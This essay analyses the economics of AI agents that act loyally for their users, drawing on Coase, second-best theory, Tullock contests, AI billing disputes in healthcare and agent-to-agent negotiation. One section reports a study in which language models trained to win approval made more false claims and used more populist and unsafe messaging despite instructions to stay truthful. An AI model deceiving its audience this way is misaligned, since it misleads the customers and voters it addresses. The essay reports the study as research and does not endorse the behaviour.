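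Coase recognised that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd so that the farmer would pay him more to reduce it. He considered this a preliminary to the agreement that wouldn't affect how many cattle the cattle-raiser ended up keeping. But Ana might waste resources by hiring a stage to make her threat believable. Even if she spends nothing, she takes money from people she otherwise has no reason to disturb. Capable agents could make this worse by finding many lawful ways to annoy people. Medema notes that free communication might make agreement less likely, because it makes threats easier to send.

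A right to quiet would stop Ana from doing this, but it could let the neighbours do something similar. In one of Coase's examples, a strip of land would cost 11 dollars to farm and produce a 10-dollar crop. If the cattle-raiser is liable for damage, the farmer can threaten to plant the strip, where the cattle would trample the crop, and then accept payment for leaving the land bare. Medema proposes specifying all the rights fully, so that nobody can create a new claim in order to sell it. A legislature would then need to foresee every kind of nuisance, including those agents have yet to invent.

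### People with no agent

Suppose Ana has the right to make noise and five of her ten neighbours have no agent. The other five will together pay at most 50 pounds to stop her, so Ana holds a concert that is worth 60 pounds to her and does 100 pounds of harm. If the neighbours instead have a right to quiet, Ana's agent must find another way to ask the five without agents, or the concert will go ahead without their consent.

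Krier proposes public funding for basic agents, which he compares to public defenders and Swedish school vouchers. He expects the cost to fall as the technology spreads. He would pay generously for help with democratic decisions, health care and education, but not with quarrels over garage parking. A dispute over café noise seems closer to the parking quarrel, so poorer neighbours might still go unrepresented. He also suggests a basic allowance of computing power that people could spend as they liked, which would serve these neighbours better.

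A voucher would give Ben a negotiator but no money to negotiate with. It also can't easily provide representation for people who haven't been born or moved in yet, and some agents may be better than others. In comments at the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, one reader worried that people with more powerful agents could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever enforced it. Another objected that some of the friction Krier wants to remove is useful, because effort can show how much somebody cares.

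### From thermostats to factories

Economists disagree about how far the Coase theorem applies in practice. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) found six environmental economics textbooks that treat it as a curiosity with little practical value, and eight others that take a different view. Medema thinks no real policy problem meets its conditions and recommends using it as a benchmark, much like the first welfare theorem.

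Krier expects people to start with small problems, such as having agents set an office thermostat or divide the chores in a shared flat, and move on to larger ones as they come to trust the results. Bargaining seems most promising in these small cases. Flatmates know roughly what the others want, can easily reach each other, and have to go on living together if one of them bluffs. The factory with 10,000 neighbours is much harder, because each neighbour can hide their true losses and leave the rest to pay, so even a very successful trial with thermostats would be little evidence that agents could make the factory cleaner.

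## The theory of the second best: when better advocates make things worse

Real markets break several conditions of the first welfare theorem at once. A defender of loyal agents can accept this and still expect them to help. Agents make buyers better informed and sellers more competitive, and the defender expects a market closer to the ideal to give better results.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in their 1956 article, *The General Theory of Second Best*, that this doesn't follow. If an economy cannot meet one condition of efficiency, meeting more of the others need not improve the result and may make it worse. The best outcome still within reach, the "second best", may require breaking conditions that an ideal economy would meet. Lipsey (2012) restates the result in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, saying that the effect of any one policy change on welfare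 depends on the circumstances in which it happens.

### The polluting monopolist

Suppose one company sells all the weedkiller in a district. Each litre costs 2 pounds to make and does 4 pounds' worth of damage to local beekeepers, who receive no compensation. To sell *Q* litres a day, the company must set a price of *P* = 10 − *Q* pounds.

Two of the theorem's conditions fail here, because the company sets its own price and nobody pays for the damage. The company's daily profit is (*P* − 2)*Q*, or (8 − *Q*)*Q*, which is highest at 4 litres, so it charges 6 pounds a litre. This happens to equal the full cost of a litre, 2 pounds to make it and 4 pounds of damage. People therefore buy weedkiller only when it is worth at least its full cost to them, and 4 litres is the efficient quantity.

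Now suppose the customers get loyal agents. The agents find out what weedkiller costs to make, and they all refuse to pay more than 2 pounds a litre.

| | Company charges 6 | Agents force the price down to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Litres sold a day | 4 | 8 |
| Customers' gain | 8 | 32 |
| Company's profit | 16 | 0 |
| Beekeepers' loss | −16 | −32 |
| Net benefit | 8 | 0 |

The agents have served their customers perfectly, and the price now equals the cost of production, as it would in a competitive market. But the extra four litres are worth only 2 to 6 pounds each to their buyers, and each costs 6 pounds including the pollution damage. The company's high price had kept those litres from being sold, as a pollution tax would.

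Economists credit the point to James Buchanan. *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation* (Fullerton and Metcalf, 2002) explains that Arthur Pigou had proposed a tax on pollution equal to the damage it does. Buchanan noted in 1969 that this tax needs adjusting when the polluter is a monopolist, because monopoly is a reason to want more output and pollution is a reason to want less. If the government taxed weedkiller at 4 pounds a litre, the company would sell only 2 litres, at 8 pounds each, and the net benefit would fall from 8 pounds to 6.

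| Net benefit | No tax | Tax of 4 pounds a litre |
|---|---|---|
| Company sets the price | 8 | 6 |
| Agents force the price down to cost | 0 | 8 |

Either reform alone makes things worse, but together they restore the efficient quantity. The total is the same as with neither reform, except that the company's 16 pounds of profit has become 16 pounds of tax revenue, exactly enough to compensate the beekeepers. By an impartial standard this is probably the best of the four outcomes, so the case for loyal agents may depend on whether the government taxes pollution.

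Whether the agents help also depends on how bad the pollution is. If each litre does *h* pounds of damage and there is no tax, the net benefit is 24 − 4*h* when the company sets the price and 32 − 8*h* when the agents do. The agents therefore increase the net benefit whenever the damage is less than 2 pounds a litre. At 1 pound, they raise it from 20 to 24.

Fullerton and Metcalf cite data from the 1970s in which a substantial number of industries had high levels of both market power and pollution. The largest example may be oil, where the OPEC cartel holds back production to raise the price. Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues (2024), in *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, estimate that market power in oil prevented more than 67 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1970 and 2021, equivalent to about three years of current oil consumption. They value the avoided damage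 at $4,073 billion, substantially more than their estimate of what market power cost the world in other ways.

That valuation assumes each tonne does 250 dollars of damage, and the comparison is with a modelled competitive industry that never existed. Some of the unsold oil may also be extracted later. Asker and colleagues do not recommend cartels as a climate policy, and they leave out the transfer of wealth from countries that buy oil to countries that sell it, which an impartial standard would have to account for.

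### Algorithms that refuse good purchases

The weedkiller agents got a low price by refusing to pay a higher one, even for customers who would have gained from buying at 6 pounds. *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations* (Ichihashi and Smolin, 2025) works out when such refusals benefit the buyer.

In their basic model, an algorithm's recommendation can depend on both what a product is worth to Ana and its price. The seller knows her cost and how the algorithm works, but not what the product is worth to Ana. The seller sets a price, and Ana can buy only if the algorithm recommends the product. In their main example, scaled here to pounds, the product's value to Ana and its cost to the seller are each equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £100.

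Under the obvious rule, the algorithm recommends the product whenever it is worth at least its price, and a seller with a cost of 20 pounds would charge 60. But Ana does better if the value required for a recommendation rises faster than the price. Suppose the algorithm recommends the product only when its value is at least four times the price, minus 100 pounds. If the seller charges 30 pounds, the algorithm recommends the product 80% of the time and the seller's expected profit is 8 pounds. At 35 pounds, the seller makes a sale 60% of the time and expects a profit of 9 pounds. At 40, the chance of a sale falls to 40% and the expected profit to 8 pounds. The seller therefore charges 35 pounds instead of 60.

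This rule deliberately gets some purchases wrong. At a price of 35 pounds, the algorithm won't recommend a product worth 38, so Ana misses a gain of 3. At a price of 30, it will recommend a product worth only 20, so she loses 10. Both errors encourage lower prices, because the seller loses sales by charging more and gains extra sales by charging less. Ana should still follow the advice, because the products it recommends at any given price are worth twice that price on average.

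Averaging over all possible values and costs gives the following expected gains.

| Algorithm | Ana | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends whatever is worth its price | 4.2 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Best for Ana | 8.3 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| Best for the seller | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

With these numbers, the best algorithm for Ana doubles her gain entirely at the seller's expense. The most efficient algorithm is the one best for the seller. It recommends so many poor bargains that the average product it recommends is worth exactly its price, and Ana gains nothing. The seller then keeps the whole gain from trade, and so has no reason to set a price that prevents a worthwhile sale. Ichihashi and Smolin show more generally that once an algorithm gives the buyer more weight than the seller, giving the buyer still more weight reduces the total gain. An impartial standard might still favour Ana's algorithm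 if she is much poorer than the seller.

The conflict arises because only the seller knows her cost. If everyone knew it was 20 pounds, the algorithm could adopt a rule of recommending the product only when its price was exactly 20. Ana would then get the whole gain and no worthwhile sale would be lost, although the slightest rise in the seller's cost would end all trade. The weedkiller agents used this strategy, and it was inefficient there only because the weedkiller harmed the bees.

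In *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Consumption*, an earlier version of the work, Ichihashi and Smolin (2023) report that giving the algorithm more precise information about the buyer raises the highest price sellers charge in equilibrium, and may raise prices whatever the seller's cost.

### Loyalty in each choice and loyalty as a policy

"Serve your principal" can therefore mean two things. An agent is loyal in each choice if it always takes the option that is best for its principal at that moment. It is loyal as a policy if it follows the rule that serves its principal best after other people have adjusted to it. When Ana's agent turns down a product worth 38 pounds at a price of 35, it is loyal only as a policy.

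The difference matters most when sellers know a lot about buyers. If a seller can tell that a coat is worth 60 pounds to Ben, an agent that accepts any worthwhile purchase will let the seller charge 60, and Ben gains nothing. With costs distributed as in the example above, the agent does best to refuse any price above 30 pounds, half the coat's value to Ben. A seller whose cost is below 30 will then charge 30. Ichihashi and Smolin find that when buyers use the best algorithm, sellers make no more profit on average from learning what products are worth to buyers, and buyers as a whole lose nothing. Prices vary more, but the gains are more equal in the basic model, because people who value the product less pay less. This partly answers the earlier worry about hotels that quote each guest a personal price.

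The policy works only if sellers know about it and believe the agent will stick to it. A seller who expects Ben's agent to give in at 59 pounds has no reason to offer 30. Software may stick to an unpleasant rule better than people do, but Ben could still override it when he really wants the coat.

If a shop posts one price for thousands of customers, Ana's agent can't change it alone, and refusing a good purchase just costs her 3 pounds. A company that sets the rule for millions of users' agents could change the price. But each user would then prefer to free-ride, with an agent that accepts good purchases while everyone else's refuses them. In such markets, a company that makes loyalty its policy is being loyal to its users as a group, which may not be what it promised Ana.

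It is also harder to check. A tester who saw an agent reject a good purchase would probably record a mistake, as would most of the shopping experiments described earlier. Ichihashi and Smolin say that regulators and others who assess algorithms should consider the strategic context. But a company that steers its users towards a partner's products could use that context as an excuse, so a regulator would need to look at prices across the whole market as well as individual recommendations.

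### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that we can't presume better advocates improve an imperfect market, but it doesn't justify presuming that they make it worse. So it isn't enough to object to Ana's agent because the economy is already imperfect, or to defend it because it makes one market more competitive.

*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article from the Cato Journal, goes further and dismisses the second-best theorem as part of a blackboard model that can't help with public questions. The article may be right that nobody can calculate the second best for a whole economy. But the first welfare theorem comes from the same blackboard model, so a defender of loyal agents can't easily rely on it while dismissing the second-best theorem.

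A better reply is that many distortions barely affect each other. Suppose agents haggle a hotel's price down slightly, to 10 pounds above what a room costs to provide, and 100 more guests book. Sixty of them would otherwise have stayed in guesthouses that take bookings only by phone and charge 20 pounds above cost. These guests gain little because the price cut is small, but the hotel earns 10 pounds from each while the guesthouses lose 20, for an overall loss of 600 pounds. The other forty would have stayed at home, so their bookings add 400 pounds, leaving a net loss of 200 pounds. If only twenty guests had come from guesthouses, there would have been a net gain of 600 pounds.

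In general, the effect of a small change is roughly

Δ*W* = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ) Δ*q*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the price of product *i*, *s*ᵢ is its full cost, including harm to outsiders, and Δ*q*ᵢ is the change in how much people buy. A distortion elsewhere matters only if the agents change how much people buy there. Overpriced guesthouses in another country are no reason to worry about haggling over this hotel. Economists use similar reasoning to evaluate public projects, an approach that *Second-Best Theory* (2017) associates with Arnold Harberger.

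The example also suggests a partial reform that would help. If the agents had lowered the guesthouses' prices instead, every guest who switched from the hotel would have added about 10 pounds to the total, and every new guest about 20. Lowering the largest markup helps as long as the customers it attracts come from products with smaller markups and there is no uncompensated harm. Harris (1981) surveyed the search for rules of this kind, which economists call piecemeal policy.

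The economist Ng claimed more broadly that when neither the first nor the second best is achievable, the best policy in quite general circumstances is to meet the ordinary efficiency conditions one at a time. Lipsey rejects this. Ng's position seems reasonable when we know nothing about the side effects, because we can then judge only by the direct gain from a lower markup. It is much weaker when we know whether the side effects are good or bad, as we do with weedkiller.

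Agents can also have good side effects. Fullerton and Metcalf describe work by Browning showing that monopoly prices reduce what wages will buy, which discourages work further when taxes already discourage it. Agents that lower those prices should therefore make work slightly more worthwhile. In health insurance, however, the side effects can be harmful. Benjamin Handel found that helping employees choose better plans could lower total welfare.

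*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends this reasoning beyond prices to the choice of normative principles. The paper is also an objection to the philosopher Joseph Heath, who derives rules of business ethics from the conditions for efficient markets.

To judge whether better agents would improve a particular market, one would need to know:

- **The full cost of the product.** If the price is already at or below this cost, agents that lower it further will do harm unless they also reduce the cost.
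- **How much more people will buy.** A lower price that leaves sales unchanged is only a transfer from sellers to buyers.
- **What they will stop buying.** The loss could be large if they leave products with high markups, and there could be a gain if they leave products that pollute.
- **Who will supply the extra units.** Asker and colleagues found that OPEC's restrictions shifted production towards dirtier oil fields, which offset a small part of the benefit from lower sales.
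- **Which other policies are in place.** A pollution tax made the weedkiller agents harmless.
- **How sellers will respond.** They may change their prices, their products or what they reveal.
- **Who gains and who loses.** Lower prices may be worth some inefficiency if the buyers are poor, but the people harmed may be poorer still.

Ana's agent will know little of this beyond her own purchases. An AI company with millions of users could find out much more, and a regulator could require it to share what it learns.

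## Contests for a fixed prize

The agents that forced down the price of weedkiller at least changed how much of it people bought. In some competitions, effort changes only who wins. Corchón's *The theory of contests* describes general equilibrium theory, which includes the welfare theorems, as the study of people who voluntarily trade well-defined property rights. In a contest, rivals instead spend money to determine who gets the property.

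### Prizes, ranks and transfers

In a zero-sum contest, one side's winnings equal the other side's losses. Suppose Ana and her landlord Ben both claim her 1,000-pound deposit, and an independent adjudicator will award it to one of them. Their agents can only affect who gets the money, so whatever the agents spend on the argument leaves Ana and Ben with less between them.

A positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on how it ranks against what others have. Fred Hirsch, who introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), compared the competition for such goods to a crowd in which everybody stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. The economist Robert Frank points out that some goods are much more positional than others. Many people would accept a smaller house if it were bigger than their neighbours' houses, but few would accept a shorter holiday just to have a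 longer one than other people. The top place in a search listing is almost purely positional. If an agent rewrites a café's website and moves the café from fifth to first, four other cafés each drop a place.

In the 1960s, Gordon Tullock studied competition for transfers. Stealing a television only transfers it from one person to another, but the time the burglar spends and the money the neighbours spend on locks are wasted, because they produce nothing. Tullock saw the same waste when companies lobby for tariffs.

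### How much rivals spend

The hiring example at the start fixed the price of an agent at 200 pounds. In Tullock's contest model, each side chooses how much effort to buy, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, as with raffle tickets.

Suppose *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and effort costs *c* pounds a unit. If one rival buys *x* units and everybody together buys *X*, that rival's expected gain is

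*Vx*/*X* − *cx*

One more unit of effort adds about *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² to the rival's expected winnings and costs *c*, so the rival stops buying when the two are equal. Equal rivals all buy the same amount, which means that *X* = *nx*. Substituting this gives

*V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = *c*, and so *cx* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*²

For a prize of 1,000 pounds, the results are as follows.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain |
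|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 |

Ana and Ben therefore waste half the deposit between them. Neither can do better by changing only their own spending. If Ben spends 250 pounds and Ana cuts her spending to 200, her chance of winning falls to 44% and her expected gain to 244 pounds. If she spends 300 instead, her expected gain also falls, to 245 pounds.

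### What happens when effort gets cheaper

The cost of a unit of effort, *c*, affects how much effort the rivals buy but not how much they spend. Suppose a housing adviser charges 25 pounds an hour, and Ana and Ben each buy ten hours. If an AI agent can then do an hour's worth of the same work for 25 pence, each buys a thousand hours' worth. They still spend 250 pounds each and have an even chance of winning.

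The adjudicator is worse off, though. If each hour's work produces a page that takes two minutes to read, the reading grows from 40 minutes to nearly 67 hours. Cheaper effort does not necessarily end the waste, and it can create more work for other people.

This result depends mostly on the raffle rule, under which only the ratio of the two efforts matters. If both sides double their effort, the odds stay the same and each has as much reason as before to try to get ahead. A page limit could end the race. If the adjudicator reads no more than ten pages from each side, each spends only 2.50 pounds at the new price. Spending would rise if the judge were more sensitive to differences in effort. If the chance of winning depends on the square of each side's effort, two rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth.

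The model also assumes that the price of effort falls equally for everyone and that the prize and the number of rivals stay the same. If cheap agents attract eight more people to a two-person contest, total spending rises from 500 pounds to 900. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that overconfidence brings in more entrants and that spending can then exceed the prize, so agents that make their users overconfident by flattering them could be costly. In laboratory experiments cited in *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests*, people often spend more than the model predicts, even without agents.

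Spending can also overstate the waste. If Ana pays an AI company 250 pounds for work that costs it 50 to provide, the other 200 is a transfer to the company.

### Lawyers in New Jersey

The closest human precedent comes from pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions. Under the standard procedure from 1978 to 1995, each side proposed a pay rise and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl compared the results of 814 cases in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, which grew out of a 1993 working paper. The table gives the share that employers won.

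| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer has no lawyer** | 41% | 19% |
| **Employer has a lawyer** | 71% | 45% |

A side gained a great deal by hiring a lawyer when the other side did not. When both sides hired one, employers won about as often as when neither did, and the small difference could be due to chance. In the cases where Ashenfelter and his colleagues knew both proposals, a lawyer still raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points after they allowed for how reasonable the proposals were.

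Unions paid lawyers around $5,000 a case, and employers paid up to $15,000. A permanent 1% pay rise was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 for each officer, so a difference of that size would cover a lawyer's fee in a unit of only five to ten employees. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978, and by the mid-1990s each side used them about 90% of the time.

Nobody assigned the lawyers in this comparison at random, so if they turned down weak cases, they would seem more effective than they were. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this is less of a problem in pay disputes, where a lawyer can strengthen a case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. They also cite studies that offered people lawyers at random and tended to find a benefit.

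Other disputes show a similar pattern, although it isn't always a strict prisoner's dilemma. In court-ordered arbitration in Pittsburgh, plaintiffs received 60% of their claims when neither side had a lawyer and 65% when both did. When only the plaintiff had a lawyer, the plaintiff received 82%, but the lawyer's usual one-third fee reduced this to 55%, slightly less than when neither side had one. When the defendant had a lawyer, plaintiffs with a lawyer kept 43% after the fee, while those without one received 24%. So these plaintiffs needed lawyers mainly because defendants had them.

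The New Jersey figures are good evidence that two advocates can cancel each other out. They are weaker evidence on whether AI will leave total spending unchanged, because the study's basic model treats a lawyer's fee as fixed. If AI representation cost 50 dollars and nobody could gain by buying more of it, the waste in each dispute would almost disappear, although people would then use agents in many disputes too small for a lawyer. Ashenfelter and colleagues also consider the case where extra spending improves the result. Each side then keeps spending until another dollar brings back only a dollar, much as in Tullock's model.

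### Models trained to win

Lawyers in these cases mostly wasted their clients' money. A contest can also reward methods that harm the people who judge it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini, given 20 different personalities, played the customers, voters and readers, who chose between pairs of messages. One training method taught a model to imitate the messages most of the audience preferred. Another, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience thought of each message.

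GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims and other problems. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The figures in the table are comparable because they all come from the same method, text feedback.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after |
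|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The rise in Qwen's false posts is large and clear. Llama's false sales pitches rose by only about three messages in a thousand, which is within the variation between repeated checks, and its social media posts became more accurate with training. Problems increased in nine out of ten comparisons across all the measures, which also included populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

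When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits, populism and misleading sales pitches again increased on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The results therefore support a tendency that varies with the audience. The models tested were also much smaller than today's leading systems.

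The gains in persuasion seem to carry over to people. Human readers preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. But those gains were against an untrained rival, and when models trained by the two methods competed in sales, the result was almost even. As with the lawyers, the advantage depended on the other side not having it, and customers still had to deal with any extra false claims.

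A loyal, law-abiding agent wouldn't invent a product feature, because that could break consumer protection law. But it might still call a flimsy phone case "high-quality", or accuse a candidate's opponents of attacking the constitution, if this wins more customers or votes than a duller message.

### Hospitals, insurers and medical bills

American hospitals and insurers are already using AI against each other. Infobae's *Cómo los hospitales usan IA para diagnosticar y qué hacen las aseguradoras* (2026) explains that hospital software searches medical records for secondary conditions, such as anaemia after an operation. Adding one to the bill can move a stay into a better-paid category without any change in treatment. Insurers use their own AI to search for reasons to refuse payment. Dave Mazurkiewicz, finance chief of the hospital group McLaren Health Care, says this is why his staff now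 examine the same records as the insurers.

In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a group of insurers, estimated that heavier coding of diagnoses had cost its members an extra $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Digital Trends reports in *There’s another reason to scoff at AI* that $653 million of this came from about 55,000 additional complex cases. According to Infobae, hospitals where coding grew fastest diagnosed anaemia 38% more often than similar hospitals, but gave transfusions to 16.9% of these patients, compared with 19.3% elsewhere.

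The insurers take this as a sign that the patients weren't sicker. But a hospital that looks harder for anaemia will find milder cases, which need fewer transfusions, so honest and inflated coding could both produce these figures. Hospitals say that their patients are older and sicker and that AI records this more accurately. In *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), the American Hospital Association calls the accusations unsubstantiated and complains that insurers' payment cuts force hospitals into burdensome appeals. An estimate from March put the extra cost nationwide at $2.3 billion, though Digital Health Insights cautioned that it wasn't definitive. Both sides say they are losing. An executive at the insurers' association calls the contest a one-sided massacre, while *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) contrasts the hospitals' complaint with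 the insurers' study.

Even if the insurers' estimate of 942 million dollars is right, most of that money moved from insurers to hospitals rather than being wasted, and some of it may eventually raise premiums. The waste is in the software, reviewers and appeals, which the estimate leaves out. The companies' own forecasts don't measure it either. PYMNTS reports in *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* that the insurer UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly 1 billion dollars in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA expects to save about 400 million. Adding the two savings exaggerates the benefit if part of each is money the company would otherwise have paid or lost to the other side.

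Some evidence suggests that contestants are making more effort because it has become cheaper. Healthcare Economist (2026) describes prior authorization, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. The cost of each request is falling, but the number of exchanges is rising, and one provider complains that "Bots don’t get tired of asking questions". This matches the contest model's prediction about effort, although it doesn't show what has happened to total spending.

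Prior authorization also has higher stakes than an argument over a past bill, which is largely about which of the two companies keeps the money. If an insurer wrongly refuses a treatment in advance, the patient may lose far more in health than the insurer saves.

Companies that make billing software blame the billing system, not AI, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs*. They have an interest in saying so, but the contest model partly supports them. Hospitals search for minor diagnoses because the payment rules make those diagnoses valuable. A flat payment for each operation would remove this reason to search, but it would underpay hospitals that treat sicker patients.

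### What contests can be good for

A contest can pick the right winner more often than a coin toss. Suppose Ana is entitled to her deposit, and her evidence makes each hour of effort count twice as much as Ben's. In equilibrium she wins two times out of three, and each side spends 222 pounds. A coin toss would be right half the time and cost nothing. The contest therefore produces one more correct decision in every six disputes, at a cost of 444 pounds per dispute. It is worth holding only if a correct decision is worth more than about 2,670 pounds to society, over two and a half times the deposit. It could be worth that much, because landlords who expected a coin toss would have a reason to keep every deposit. But if both agents can produce equally convincing arguments whatever the facts, Ana loses her advantage, and the contest is no more accurate than a coin toss but costs 500 pounds.

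Effort can also have value apart from the prize. A hospital's software might find a real anaemia that staff had overlooked, which could help the patient's next doctor. In New Jersey, lawyers seem to have made employers more realistic. Between 1978 and 1983, employers with lawyers offered pay rises that were on average over half a percentage point higher than those offered by employers without lawyers, though this effect later vanished.

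Useful effort may still cost more than it adds. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives an invented example in which two parties choose AI agents to negotiate a contract. One of them can add a tool that looks up market prices, which increases the joint gain but also wins its owner a larger share. When each party makes its own best choice, the owner uses the tool and they get 3.90 each. If a platform bans the tool, the owner gets slightly less, 3.85, but the other party gets 4.62. The total rises because the tool costs more than it adds to the joint gain.

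Agents can also correct an imbalance in experience, such as the one between insurers, who review claims all day, and patients, most of whom have never written an appeal. The blog Smart Insurance AI (2026) relays figures from the health research organisation KFF suggesting that patients challenge only about 1% of denied claims. Vollers (2025), in *AI vs. AI*, describes businesses and charities that now offer patients AI tools for contesting denials and bills. If many denials are wrong, these tools help people get what their insurer owes them.

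But equal strength can make a contest more wasteful. Suppose Ben's effort costs a quarter as much as Ana's because only he has an AI agent. He wins 80% of the time, and each spends 160 pounds. If Ana gets an equally good agent, each wins half the time and spends 250 pounds. Her expected gain rises from 40 pounds to 250, and Ben's falls from 640 to 250. Their total spending rises from 320 pounds to 500.

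The adjudicator might divide the deposit instead of awarding it to one side. Dickson et al. (2018), in *Rent seeking incentives in share contests*, note that Tullock's model can also describe this case, with each side's chance of winning becoming its share of the prize. If Ana and Ben have no other money and well-being is the square root of money, the gain from greater equality exactly offsets the loss from extra waste. An impartial judge would then need some other reason to prefer the equal contest, such as Ana's right to the deposit.

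The extra spending might fall again if the stronger side changes its behaviour. An insurer that expects patients to appeal may stop issuing denials it can't defend. But Jennifer Oliva, a law professor interviewed in PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, expects insurers to respond with more AI. She would prefer a system with fewer illegal denials to begin with.

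### How to tell useful contests from wasteful ones

The New Jersey table suggests an experiment in which researchers randomly give AI agents to neither side, one side or both sides in insurance disputes and compare the outcomes. If the outcomes with two agents match those with none, the agents are probably cancelling each other out.

Decisions could become more accurate without changing win rates, though. Insurers might win 45% of disputes with or without agents, but win different ones because agents on both sides helped the reviewer reject bad claims and accept good ones. Independent doctors would therefore need to judge a sample of cases without knowing who had used AI. If accuracy had improved, the researchers could compare the value of the extra correct decisions with the full cost of the agents, including reviewers' time spent reading the agents' submissions.

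## Negotiation between agents of unequal ability

The two sides of a negotiation can miss a deal that would have helped them both, unlike rivals for a fixed prize. A negotiating agent therefore adds value by finding such deals, but it also claims a larger share for its principal, which only transfers value from the other side.

### Adding value and claiming it

Suppose Ben will sell his bicycle for 80 pounds or more, and Ana will pay 120 or less. The prices that both would accept, from 80 to 120 pounds, are the zone of possible agreement. A sale at any price in this zone creates a gain of 40 pounds, because Ana values the bicycle at 40 pounds more than Ben does. At 100 pounds, they gain 20 each. At 90, Ana gains 30 and Ben gains 10. Moving the price within the zone only shifts money between them, but if their agents fail to agree, they lose the whole 40 pounds.

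Agents can also add value by improving the deal. If delivery costs Ben 5 pounds and is worth 15 to Ana, including it raises their total gain to 50 pounds.

An agent that bargains for a larger share of the gains from a deal can reduce the total. Suppose Ana would pay up to 120 pounds for something Ben would sell for as little as 80, and two ordinary agents always settle at 100. Ana switches to a tougher agent that gets the price down to 90 but drives Ben away one time in five. Her expected gain rises from 20 pounds to 24, so the tougher agent serves her better, but Ben's falls from 20 to 8 and the total falls from 40 to 32. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that some mutually beneficial deals will fail whenever each side's limit is private, but tough agents can lose more of them than necessary.

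*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) studied a large competition between AI negotiators. Dominant agents claimed more value within the deals they made, but dominance did not necessarily make agreement more likely or create more value. Warmth was crucial to success.

### Better prices for stronger agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents in a market for real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent received $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everybody had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged the goods from one of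 the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, while the median price was only $12. These averages may overstate the advantage if Opus was also better at picking opportunities. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

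In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Opus users could have made some of those deals in place of Haiku users, so the difference is not necessarily added value. The four runs produced 782 deals, an average of about 196 per run, so there is no clear sign that the mixed markets made fewer deals overall.

A good price also doesn't guarantee a worthwhile purchase. One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books. After a five-minute chat with its user, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their users, which better haggling can't fix.

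### Lost deals and bad bargains

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, negotiate over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model. Only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had one of five budgets.

Compared with negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, weaker models paid 1% to 2% more as buyers and received 7% to 14% less as sellers. The 2% came to almost $30,000 on average because expensive property dominated the figures. This comparison covers only 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, so it shows how unequal agents divide a gain but leaves out the deals they fail to reach.

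In the other results, agents lost value in different ways. The strongest haggler, o3, completed fewer deals than average at every budget. That isn't a fault at the lowest budget, which was 20% below the wholesale cost and so allowed no sensible deal. GPT-3.5 closed more deals than average but on thin margins, and GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in almost 12% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in almost 8% as a seller. If a scooter costs a shop 1,000 pounds and is worth only 800 to the customer, a sale at any price destroys 200 pounds of value.

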